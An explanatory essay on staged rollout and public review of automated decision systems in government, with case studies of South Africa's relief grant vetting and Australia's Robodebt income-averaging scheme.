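# Participatory Oversight and Phased Deployment of Automated Decision Systems in Government

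## Why staged introduction and outside review are proposed where trust is low

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or case, or informs one with a score, flag or recommendation. Governments use such systems to check benefit claims, look for fraud, sort visa applications, rank reports of possible child neglect and track vehicles. Some have saved time and made decisions more consistent, but others did serious harm before anyone outside the agency understood how they worked. Where people already distrust the agency in charge, reformers tend to make two proposals. Phased deployment means introducing a system in steps of growing reach and deciding at each step whether to continue, change or stop it. Participatory review means having the system examined by people outside the team that runs it, such as affected citizens, frontline staff or a citizen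 board. A government can adopt either proposal alone, and they rest on different arguments.

### An example from benefits administration

Suppose a city pays income support to people who earn less than a set amount, and software compares the earnings applicants report with tax records. The city could let the software reject any application where the tax record shows too much income. Or the software could add up points for features associated with past fraud, such as a recent change of address or a missing payslip, and send applications with high scores to an investigator, who decides. Both designs count as automated decision systems, although the software makes the decision only in the first. *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society groups, likewise uses a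 definition that covers hybrids in which algorithms do only part of the work.

If the cleaner reported honestly and the software flags her because one employer filed late, she is a false positive, a person or case the system has wrongly flagged. The consequences for her depend on the design, and might be three days' delay, a visit from an investigator, or a month without rent money while she appeals. Many people are exposed to such mistakes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), AI systems in the United States now make decisions that can affect tens of millions of low-income people, on matters from food assistance to disability payments.

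### Introducing a system in steps

The most cautious way to begin is a shadow run, in which the agency runs the software on real cases while caseworkers decide them as before, without seeing its output. A bug therefore cannot stop anyone's payment. Analysts later compare what the software would have done with what the caseworkers did. Because caseworkers never see the scores, the agency does not learn whether they would follow them blindly. It also cannot tell whether the software was right to flag an application unless somebody investigates it. If the agency does not pay for investigations of cases that caseworkers would have approved, it measures only how closely the software agrees with current practice, including the mistakes in that practice.

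The next stage is a pilot, a time-limited use of the system on real cases in which its output affects what happens. The UK government's *Testing and piloting services guidance note* (2021) treats the pilot as the last test before a full-scale rollout, but InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) lists "pilot / shadow mode" as a single stage. The difference between a pilot and shadow mode matters greatly to the cleaner, because only a pilot can stop her money. After a successful pilot, the agency begins a limited rollout, using the software permanently but only in some offices or for some kinds of claim, and then moves to full use.

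These steps can be combined with review gates and stop rules. A review gate is a point at which deployment may not continue until a named body has examined the system. A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which the agency ends the pilot or the system. For example, the agency might commit to withdrawing the fraud score if more than half of the flagged applicants turn out to be honest. Without a gate or a stop rule, an agency that has spent two years on a project can easily interpret almost any pilot result as a reason to continue.

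The simplest argument for phasing is that early errors affect fewer people. If the software wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest applicants, a pilot with 500 honest applicants would wrongly flag 15 people, and an official could telephone them all in an afternoon. A national system with 100,000 honest applicants would wrongly flag 3,000.

Phasing also makes it possible to return to the old system, because the old forms, the old procedures and the staff who know them still exist. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for government AI requires agencies to apply strategies for phased rollout, such as releasing a new version to a subset of users (*Statement 35*), and recommends that they define a strategy for rolling back (*Statement 36*). Restoring the earlier software is easier than reversing the harm a system has caused, since switching off the model would not return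 a tenant's home if she lost it because a payment stopped.

A staggered rollout also gives evaluators a comparison. If one office gets the software in March and another in September, they can measure how outcomes changed in each office over the summer and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. The agency can strengthen the comparison by drawing lots for which offices go early, so that the two groups differ on average only in having the software. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends that evaluators consider randomised designs first, because an agency can control access to digital tools more easily than access to a new road. It also notes that few evaluations of this kind exist so far. Its conditions for them include a large enough sample and a reasonably stable intervention. The second condition is harder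 to meet if the agency changes the system at every step.

British officials make the general case for starting small in *Test and Learn* (2026), by Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, an annex to the Treasury's handbook on evaluation. Designers make assumptions about how the public will behave, and governments often discover years later, at great expense, that the assumptions were wrong. Starting small reveals these errors sooner. Voisey and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fits badly where results take years to appear, so that teams have to rely on early signals, and where requirements are fixed, as in infrastructure or statutory systems. Much of benefits administration is statutory, so a city cannot try out a different legal entitlement in one district, though it can try out a new way of checking claims there.

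Small tests can also mislead, because a pilot office may have keen staff, extra support and simple cases. The *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, from the British government's central digital office (CDDO), warns teams not to treat pilot results as proof that a system is ready for live use. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), which followed a year of AI trials across British departments, concludes that a portfolio of tests needs to be designed to inform what comes next.

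With phasing, the agency still picks the measures, reads the results and decides whether to proceed. Phasing also mostly addresses how to introduce a system. The Federation of American Scientists complains that too many state leaders turn to that question before asking whether the system is appropriate at all. Repeated successful pilots will not make up for failing to ask that first.

### Review by people outside the agency

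Public participation can range from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. The standard classification is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks eight forms by how much power citizens hold over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and she wrote about housing and urban renewal. The right-hand column below applies her eight forms to automated decision systems.

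| Rung | What citizens can do | A possible equivalent for an automated decision system |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Manipulation, therapy | Nothing; officials use the process to win them over or "cure" them | A committee that lends its names to the launch |
| 3. Informing | Learn what officials plan | An entry in an algorithm register |
| 4. Consultation | Give an opinion | Public comments on an algorithmic impact assessment |
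| 5. Placation | Advise from a seat at the table | A few claimants on an advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate, under rules that officials cannot change alone | A joint board that must agree before rollout |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold a majority or a veto | A residents' panel that can block the system |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A claimants' organisation that commissions and manages the software |

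An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured questionnaire or report on a system's risks, which the agency completes before using the system. The most important break in Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation falls between placation and partnership. Citizens have advisory power below this break (the right to give an opinion that the agency may ignore) and some binding power above it (the right to block or force a decision). Arnstein grouped informing, consultation and placation as "tokenism".

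Her examples are more mixed than the label suggests. In New Haven, officials called a meeting of several hundred residents about a plan already drawn up, and asked for a show of hands on whether people favoured a health clinic. In Denver, consultation changed the plan. Planners had assumed that residents, overcharged by local shops, needed consumer education. Residents explained that those shops also gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. A low rung can therefore work when officials want to listen, but it does not ensure that residents are heard when officials do not.

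The Denver story also illustrates the main practical argument for review, that affected people know things officials don't. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, gives a benefits example in *Democratizing AI*, a 2023 policy brief. A food service worker who lost his job in the pandemic had to prove his identity on an unemployment insurance website that did not work fully on a smartphone. A third of low-income people reach the internet by smartphone. Gilman argues that the designers would have found the fault if they had tested the site with such users. That seems right, and finding it took no technical expertise.

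Gilman's other reasons concern the procedure more than the product. People are readier to accept a decision, even an unwelcome one, if they understood the process and could influence it. Such a decision has more legitimacy, meaning a stronger claim to be obeyed by those who lose by it. Outside scrutiny also makes officials give reasons. The best evidence comes from environmental policy, where US federal agencies have had to publish impact statements and take public comment since 1969. Gilman cites a National Academies review that found participation was associated, on average, with better results in quality and legitimacy, though agencies that run participation well may simply be better agencies. There is even less evidence for automated systems. The Open Government Partnership describes early research as positive but says that more is needed.

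Participation has drawbacks and can be done badly. People who attend hearings tend to have more money and free time than those who don't. Intensive methods, such as a citizens' jury that spends several days with experts, influence outcomes more but include fewer people. Officials comply only loosely with vague duties to consult. When Congress required states to track home care workers electronically, it also required "stakeholder input" without defining the term, and Gilman reports that labour and disability advocates were left out. She concludes that participation needs an enforceable legal mandate and must happen before officials have settled on an answer.

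### Why a human checker is a weak safeguard

Many governments address worries about automation with a less demanding safeguard, a "human in the loop" who approves or overrides each of the software's recommendations. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

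Ben Green argues that none of these requirements works as its drafters hope. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages rubber-stamping, because the ban no longer applies once an official clicks "approve". Officials with real discretion are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. They miss problems that the software did not flag, and they follow its advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When people override the software, they often make the decision worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently set aside recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. No document in the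 survey defines "meaningful" input, and experiments suggest that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

Human oversight is difficult partly because an agency buys software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. The evidence is mixed, and Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many erroneous scores. But he also objects that having a person check a bad system makes it look acceptable and shifts blame onto lower-level staff, even if the checking is perfect. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man on the basis of a face match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy detective work.

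Green would replace this arrangement with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. In stage one the agency writes a public justification, which has to deal with several matters:

- whether the use crosses a red line, such as a violation of fundamental rights, that no gain in accuracy could excuse;
- how much the decision depends on individual judgement, since the more it does, the less place an algorithm has in it;
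- whether tests show the algorithm to be accurate and fair enough for the stakes;
- whether experiments, with laypeople and then with practitioners, show that staff using the tool decide better than staff without it;
- how the agency will monitor staff and software after launch.

The experiments with practitioners would fill the gap that a shadow run leaves, because officials see the score in the experiments. In stage two, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the system without approval. For cities, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and answers them.

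Council votes and notice and comment sit far apart on Arnstein's ladder. A council vote binds the agency, while notice and comment is consultation, which leaves the decision to the agency, although courts often check whether it responded to what people wrote. A council is also not the same as the people affected. In 1969, Arnstein quoted the argument that Bedford-Stuyvesant, a district with 450,000 mostly poor residents, had gone unheard for years even though New York, a city of eight million, had a perfectly good representative system. Green asks agencies for experimental proof that human checkers work, but offers much less evidence that councils or commenters catch faults. He concedes that robust public participation in these decisions remains an open challenge.

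### What low trust changes

An agency can test its software thoroughly and still persuade nobody if the public discounts whatever the agency reports. People have reason to doubt such reports. Many will have heard of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud, or of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The strongest link between staged introduction and outside review is that, where trust is low, a good pilot result is more convincing if someone the public believes has examined it.

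The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the widest measurement of attitudes, a 2025 survey across OECD member countries. Respondents rated how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six good outcomes. On average, 35 per cent were confident of none of the six, 25 per cent of one or two, 19 per cent of three or four, and 22 per cent of five or six. Respondents most often expected better-tailored services (43 per cent) and lower costs (42 per cent). Fewer expected human oversight of critical decisions (37 per cent), fair treatment (35 per cent), openness about where government uses AI (34 per cent) or protection of personal data (32 per cent).

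The 35 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because the OECD counted people as confident only if they answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Those not counted as confident include people who chose the midpoint or said they did not know, who gave up to a quarter of the answers on each question. Many of those not counted as confident are therefore undecided rather than hostile. The survey also asked about AI in government generally, and holding a general opinion does not mean that someone will sue or protest.

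People who trust their government tend to expect more good from its use of AI, but high-trust countries are not reliably more optimistic than others. Norway is among the countries where more than 40 per cent of people have low confidence in government AI. A minister therefore cannot infer from a high national trust score that the public will accept a new system without protest. The breakdown by group is probably more useful. Among people who feel they may face discrimination, 40 per cent were not confident of any good outcome, and among the financially insecure the figure was 37 per cent. Benefit and fraud systems are likely to affect people in both groups.

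Of the views of government the OECD examined, the belief that government would regulate new technologies appropriately correlated most strongly with optimism. On average, people who held this belief were confident of 0.75 more outcomes, out of six, than otherwise similar people. This is consistent with the idea that visible safeguards help, but a trusting temperament could explain both the belief and the optimism. Only experiments that vary the safeguard can separate the two explanations.

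Distrust can extend to the review itself, however. Only 32 per cent of respondents in the same survey thought their government likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation. Half a century earlier, Arnstein described how past experience produces this distrust. A federal staff study of Model Cities found residents "extremely suspicious" of the new participation scheme because of what local officials had done before. One woman, tired of attitude surveys, said nothing came of them except that the interviewer got three dollars an hour and her washing did not get done. An agency that holds a hearing and ignores the answers gives people more reason for distrust. Gilman likewise warns that, with automated systems, participation used only for show creates new distrust.

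Where citizens were too embittered to sit on a joint board, Arnstein suggested they form a parallel body of their own, with a veto if negotiation failed. In Philadelphia's milder version, the residents' organisation held five of eleven seats on the policy committee and received more than $20,000 a month, which it used to pay its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. By Arnstein's count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the change.

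### How to judge the results

Resistance is observable opposition to a system, such as lawsuits, protests, staff refusal, resignations, complaints or hostile votes. It is easier to count than distrust, but its absence is weak evidence of trust, because people do not protest against software they have never heard of and claimants without lawyers rarely sue. A review that publishes a system's details may raise the number of complaints at first, which can be a sign that the review is working.

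Time added means the number of months by which the gate delayed the agency's start. It excludes delays from other causes, such as procurement and bad data, though both sides in a dispute have a motive to blame the review for those too.

Changes made are differences between the system before and after review, such as removing a variable, moving a threshold, forbidding a use, or dropping the project. It is useful to ask whether the agency would have made these changes without the review.

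Harm avoided is the hardest to establish, because it did not happen. Sometimes a pilot gives an error rate, which can be used to estimate how many people the system would have wrongly flagged in full use, but often there is only a judgement that harm was avoided.

### When a review gate pays

A gate takes time whether or not there is anything to find. A simple test weighs that cost against the chance of a catch. Let *p* be the chance that the system is faulty, *q* the chance that the gate catches the fault, and *H* the harm avoided if it does. Let *d* be the months of delay and *B* the monthly benefit of a sound system. With probability *p* × *q* the gate prevents harm worth *H*. With probability 1 − *p* the system was sound all along, and the public has waited *d* months for a benefit of *B* a month. (Delay to a faulty system counts as no loss.) The gate pays when

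*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *B*

Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, the gate catches half of all faults, each caught fault saves $60 million, the review takes six months, and a sound system saves $0.5 million a month. The expected saving from catching faults is 0.2 × 0.5 × $60 million = $6 million, and the expected loss from delaying a sound system is 0.8 × 6 × $0.5 million = $2.4 million. On these invented figures, the gate is worth having if the delay is shorter than 15 months. With a six-month delay, it is worth having as long as the reviewers catch more than one fault in five.

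The formula shows why the reviewing body's power matters. If the body can only advise, and the agency acts on one adverse finding in three (again an invented figure), the effective value of *q* falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. The expected gain drops to $2 million, and the gate is no longer worth having. Phasing can raise or lower this gain. Results from a shadow run raise *q* because they give reviewers better evidence than promotional material does. But a careful pilot also exposes some of the faults and limits the damage from others, so a gate placed after it has less loss left to prevent.

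The test leaves out the cost of the review and the chance that a gate permanently blocks a sound system. It also leaves out improvements to systems that were already acceptable, lawsuits avoided, and the care developers take when they know outsiders will review their work. It counts delayed benefits as lost, but if a system will run for ten years whenever it starts, delay only postpones its savings. Nobody knows *p* or *q* in advance, and distrust is roughly a disagreement about *p*, which the agency will usually estimate to be lower than claimants do.

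The calculation also combines gains and losses that fall to different people. *B* is mostly money that the treasury saves, while *H* includes months in which honest applicants went without money for rent or food. Some of the harms in *H* should not be in the calculation at all. If a system treats applicants worse because of their nationality, or cuts off payments without giving reasons or a chance to appeal, no value of *B* makes that lawful. Green's red lines rule out such a system before *B* and *H* are compared.

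## South Africa's relief grant: automated vetting launched without stages or outside review

South Africa opened its Social Relief of Distress grant to the whole country on a single day in May 2020, using software to decide who was poor enough to receive it. The government did not pilot the vetting or require a review before launching it. Most of the outside scrutiny has come since then, from the courts.

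### An emergency payment

The president announced the grant on 21 April 2020, during a strict lockdown. *Social Protection in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gronbach, Seekings and Megannon, 2022) explains that it broke with long-standing policy. South Africa already paid grants for children, old people and disabled people, but its governments had repeatedly rejected a basic income for unemployed adults. The new six-month grant was R350 a month (about $23), well below the food poverty line of R585.

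The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which pays the country's grants, had closed its offices, so a ministerial direction waived the usual requirement that an official be present when someone applied. The agency worked with private companies to set up the country's first automated application system for grants. Applications opened on 11 May, and SASSA (2020) counted 3,585,040 of them within three days.

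The agency described one test, but only of payments. Mzekandaba (2020) reported in *SASSA promises accelerated COVID-19 grant payments* that the agency sent money to ten people and nine received it. The tenth had entered his details incorrectly.

Experts had some say in the design through an advisory task team, which proposed a vetting process in early April and consulted the payments industry on how to get money to people. The team favoured payment by mobile phone, but in the first year most recipients had to collect cash at post offices. It also suggested checking applicants' bank accounts. The agency at first dropped that idea as too costly and complex, but the checks later became the most disputed part of the system.

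Applicants had reason to be wary of the agency. In 2012 it had hired Cash Paymaster Services to pay all social grants. Firms in the same corporate group sold recipients loans, airtime and funeral insurance, and took the money directly from their accounts, often without their knowledge. The Black Sash, a human rights organisation, estimated that this affected 2.3 million of 10 million accounts. A parliamentary committee put the unlawful deductions at close to R800 million, of which the authorities had recovered R1.5 million. The OECD's survey of attitudes did not cover South Africa, so it does not show how many people there distrusted the agency.

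### How the software decides

Take a man of 30 who has lost his casual work. He can apply through a text menu that works on any phone, through WhatsApp or on a website. In 2020 four in five applicants used the text menu, the only free channel. He gives his identity number, name, address and phone number, and consents to checks. The form that later went before the court also asked how he obtained basic necessities and how much money he had received in the past month, including gifts. The checks then run in roughly this order:

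1. The agency removes duplicate and incomplete applications.
2. It compares his identity number with the population register, its own grant records, the Unemployment Insurance Fund (UIF), the student aid scheme and government payrolls. A record of other state support leads to a refusal.
3. The tax authority looks for signs of formal employment.
4. Under regulations of April 2022, his bank reports whether the month's deposits exceed an income threshold, R624 since August 2022. If they do, the agency refuses him.

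The bank result overrides the databases if they conflict. The checks repeat every month, so an applicant can qualify in June and lose the grant in July.

If his sister sends him R400 for their mother's medicine and a friend repays a R250 loan, his deposits total R650 and he fails, although he has earned nothing. According to Gronbach and colleagues, the agency acknowledged that this could exclude eligible people but said it lacked the capacity to examine individual transactions.

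Applicants receive refusals by text message. In 2020 these messages gave no reason. Applicants had 15 days to email the agency and apply again, and the agency then ran the same checks. It began giving reasons after it relaunched the grant in August 2021. The 2022 regulations gave applicants 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal appointed by the minister. They barred any evidence that the applicant had not supplied the first time, so someone refused because of an old employment record could not send the tribunal a dismissal letter.

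### Refusals and appeals

By 31 May 2020, SASSA (2020) had received 6.3 million valid applications, refused about 1.6 million and paid 116,867 people. SASSA itself found the number of refusals suspicious and asked for a newer copy of the UIF database. It then found that 85 per cent of the refusals based on the old copy were wrong. Since more than 70 per cent of all refusals had relied on that copy, about six in ten refused applicants had been wrongly refused. That fits the figure of about 900,000 people in SAnews' *Over four million social relief grant applications approved*. The Auditor-General also found the opposite problem, with about 30,000 people receiving the grant while getting other government relief.

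A second mass refusal followed in August 2020, when SASSA started using a bank test and refused about 1.9 million people it had already been paying. The next month it said it would reconsider the test. By the 2021 relaunch the agency was using the test only on appeals, but the April 2022 regulations brought it back for everyone.

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Twala (2025), *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judgment in the later case against the grant's rules. The 2026 figures are those the appeal court heard, as reported in GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

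| Date | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022, under the new rules | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |
| August 2026 | about 15 million people on the system | about 8.5 million | 57% |

The parties agreed that the stricter criteria caused the collapse in approvals in April 2022, but the share of applications approved did not change. Nearly all of the fall came from people who did not apply, and a count of wrong refusals would not include them.

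The error rate of the later checks is uncertain. An October 2021 report by a University of Cape Town research unit and a Treasury team estimated that the system falsely rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million people. The report inferred this from unemployment data more than a year old and from how often people move in and out of work, not from an audit. Gronbach and colleagues thought that the databases were more or less up to date by then. They also concluded from household surveys that the grant had largely reached the people it was meant for, and Moses and Woolard found South Africa's pandemic relief relatively well targeted, though a grant that goes mostly to poor people can still miss millions of them.

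The only recent totals for appeals come from the applicants' counsel, who told the appeal court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent fail, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). That would leave about 10,000 successes a month. A failure rate that high could mean that nearly all the first decisions were correct, but it would also be expected if appeals apply the same test to the same data.

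### The court case

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign of grant recipients and their supporters, sued in July 2023. They challenged the online-only rule, the database and bank checks, the ban on new evidence, the failure to pay many approved applicants, and the low values of the grant and the income threshold. Grant applicants supported the case with 79 affidavits, by the institute's count. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled almost entirely in their favour on 23 January 2025.

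| Part of the system | What Twala found | What he ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Online-only applications | They exclude people without smartphones, internet access or computer skills | Applicants may also apply at the agency's offices |
| Database checks | Both sides accepted that the data were unreliable | The rule is invalid |
| Bank check | It treats every deposit as income, whatever its purpose | The rule is invalid |
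| Meaning of "income" | Loans, gifts and one-off payments do not count | Only regular money from work, business or investments counts |
| Appeals | The government conceded that the process was too narrow | Applicants may submit new evidence |

Twala also gave the government four months to produce plans for paying approved applicants on time and for raising the grant and the threshold. The government had asked for about two years. Between 10 and 15 per cent of approved applicants were going unpaid each month. Twala ruled for the government on one point, that it was legitimate to ask applicants about gifts and other support.

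Twala agreed that a state paying out public money needs safeguards against fraud. But the government accepted that some 18.3 million people might qualify and had budgeted for only 10.5 million, and he concluded that it kept the checks, despite knowing their faults, to limit the number of recipients. The Treasury denied this motive. It argued that the online process and the bank test excluded people who did not qualify, that no other method proved individual income as reliably, and that a wider appeal process could correct mistakes.

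The government appealed. According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the Treasury argues that Twala mistook a limited relief measure for a general anti-poverty grant. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its counsel said the judge had not properly assessed its evidence on public finances and had intruded on decisions that belong to the government. He put the cost of the changes at between R93 billion and R139 billion, depending on how much the grant and threshold rose. Counsel for the agency warned of "administrative paralysis" if officials had to replace the software. He acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the records corrected. The applicants' counsel replied that existing recipients would stay on the system and that only the minority who could not apply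 online would need to visit an office.

The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The grant, now R370, runs until March 2028, and the monthly bank checks continue. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice complains that the Treasury has meanwhile pressed the agency to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people. The institute is a party to the case, but if it is right, the system is growing while its legality is undecided.

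### Whether the emergency justified skipping stages

The emergency argument is strong for May 2020. In the calculation of when a review gate is worthwhile, the monthly benefit *B* was food for people who had just lost their incomes, so a six-month review would have been indefensible. The government also had a fixed sum of about R18.2 billion and risked paying people who already had support.

But the vetting caused delays. The agency told Mzekandaba that negotiations with the institutions involved had held up payments, but that excluding ineligible applicants had made the delays worthwhile. Neighbouring Namibia made its first emergency payments on 16 April and had approved 576,000 applications by the end of that month, according to GroundUp's *SASSA's big test*. Namibia is far smaller, so the comparison shows only that long delays were not inevitable.

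The agency could have tested the UIF data in perhaps a day by telephoning 20 people refused because of a UIF record. It could have expected about 17 of them to be eligible. A shadow run that only counted matches would have missed these wrongful refusals, because the database would have appeared to be working normally.

The agency could also have let the payments go ahead and phased in the refusals. If it had paid everyone who passed the basic identity checks for one month while it investigated the 1.6 million doubtful cases, the extra payments would have cost R560 million. About 900,000 of those people turned out to qualify, so the money wrongly spent would have been at most about R245 million, or 1.3 per cent of the budget. (This ignores the cost of stopping payments later, and any ineligible people whom easier rules might have attracted.) In late May the agency valued the payments its checks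 had prevented at close to R14 million, which is one month's grant for 40,000 people. One month's grant for the 900,000 who qualified comes to R315 million. Most of them could expect back payment, but a payment in July would come too late to buy the food they needed in May.

The argument also weakens with time. The grant stopped from May to July 2021, which gave the agency three months to test its systems. When applications reopened that August, the application channels were overloaded again. The strictest rules, which made the bank check decisive and allowed only online applications, date from April 2022, when the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary social assistance law. By then the agency had two years of experience, and the lockdown that had closed its offices was long over.

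### What a pilot could have caught

Testing on a few hundred real cases would probably have exposed several ordinary errors. The UIF data were out of date. The student aid file listed everyone who had ever applied for aid, including those who never received any. The text messages were long and only in English. Most people who chose payment by phone failed the check that the number was registered in their own name. A pilot that small would probably not have exposed the crashes, because it puts little load on a system. Opening applications province by province would have helped with those.

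A pilot would also have shown that the bank test counts loans as wages, but the agency already knew this. In August 2020 it had, in effect, accidentally piloted the test on the whole caseload, with 1.9 million refusals in a month. The agency backed down, but less than two years later the government wrote the test into regulations. The bank test would have passed any pilot that measured success by whether spending stayed within budget.

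The government chose to write the low threshold, the limit on total spending and the exclusion of new evidence from appeals into regulations, so better data would not have changed them. The applicants' counsel also objected to policy, telling the appeal court that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should openly change the criteria for the grant and stop relying on obstacles and faulty records.

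Consulting applicants would probably have helped more than consulting experts, since the expert team had proposed a bank check. Anyone who shares an account with relatives could have explained the problem with that check. It is doubtful that officials would have acted on the explanation, given what they did with their own evidence. The agency corrected the UIF error voluntarily, but changes to the rules tended to require a lawsuit. In June 2020 a court ordered the government to admit asylum seekers, and the agency opened a portal for them on 3 August. In June 2022 the Black Sash sued over an income threshold that the government had just cut from R595 to R350, and a settlement raised it to R624 by August.

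A citizen board with binding power might have forced such changes earlier. It would also have faced the Treasury's objection to Twala's ruling, that people who do not have to raise the money should not decide how many others receive it. A board could avoid most of that objection if its veto covered the accuracy of the checks and left the threshold and the size of the grant to elected politicians. It would still be hard to decide whether the veto should cover the bank test, because the Treasury estimates that excluding loans and gifts from "income" would cost up to R60 billion a year.

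## Benefit checks in Britain and Australia: tested in stages by the department alone

Unlike South Africa's agency, which went straight to a national launch, Australia and Britain began their automated benefit checks with small trials and expanded them over several years. In both countries, the department that owned the system also designed the trials, interpreted the results and decided when to expand. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The British checks have done no known harm on that scale, so they show more fairly how much a department can learn by testing its own system.

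### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia assesses unemployment and student benefits each fortnight, so someone who earns well in November and nothing in February can claim the full benefit in February. But the tax office mostly held a single earnings figure for the year, so Robodebt used income averaging. The software divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights, compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time, and treated any excess as undeclared income.

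Suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, $26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in all. The software spreads her $26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, assigning $1,000 to each. If we use invented rates and say the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, an income of $1,000 cuts it by $450. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, a total debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

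Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim these benefits because their earnings have just changed. The method was least accurate for people with changing earnings, who were also the people it was most likely to check.

The shop worker could clear the debt only by proving what she had earned, perhaps years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that told people to check the tax data and upload payslips and bank statements, but did not explain why or how a debt had arisen. Many people could not resolve the matter at an office or by phone, and some felt pressured to borrow or draw on their pensions early to pay. Others had left the benefit system and did not know they had a debt.

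### From a pilot to 20,000 letters a week

Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, says the pilot began in early 2015 and was followed by a series of versions, under different names, that ran until late 2019. The government put the scheme into its 2015 budget and enlarged it in later ones, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry held in 2022 and 2023. Each stage was therefore expected to save money from the start.

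At first, staff handled the cases. In July 2016 the department released an online version to a limited group, then opened it generally that September. By the end of the year it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. As the volume rose, the department did less checking and left claimants to do work that investigators used to do, such as asking an employer when the wages were earned.

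Staged trials like these do not expose a fault that nobody is looking for. If a department judges a trial by the debts it raises, false debts make averaging look more successful. Staff could have found the errors by comparing a hundred averaged debts with the claimants' payslips. No trial could establish whether the law allowed averaged debts at all, which was a question for lawyers. The Royal Commission called it remarkable how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality, as Mortgage Business reports in *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

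The government did have legal advice, along with several later warnings:

| When | Who warned | What they said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department | Averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation | The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left this out |
| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and kept averaging |
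| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government | The letters were unclear, and the rollout should have been more gradual | The department improved the letters, and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | The debts were probably unlawful | The advice stayed in draft |

The Ombudsman, whose investigation was a limited form of outside review, recommended better phasing. He accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department held, but did not decide whether they were lawful. A more gradual rollout would have harmed fewer people in the first months, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

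In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the next government accused its predecessors' ministers of ignoring victims, public servants, community groups and legal experts for almost five years. This is one party's account of another, but the dates in the table are consistent with it. As in South Africa, it took a lawsuit to change the rule. In November 2019 the government at the time conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

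### The cost, and the rules since

The government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts and collected less than half of that. According to The New Daily (2023), it took more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The 2020 settlement fund was $112 million, including legal costs, according to BTW Media. That comes to less than $300 for each person who had paid. Press reports put the settlement at $1.2 billion, most of which consisted of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a second claim.

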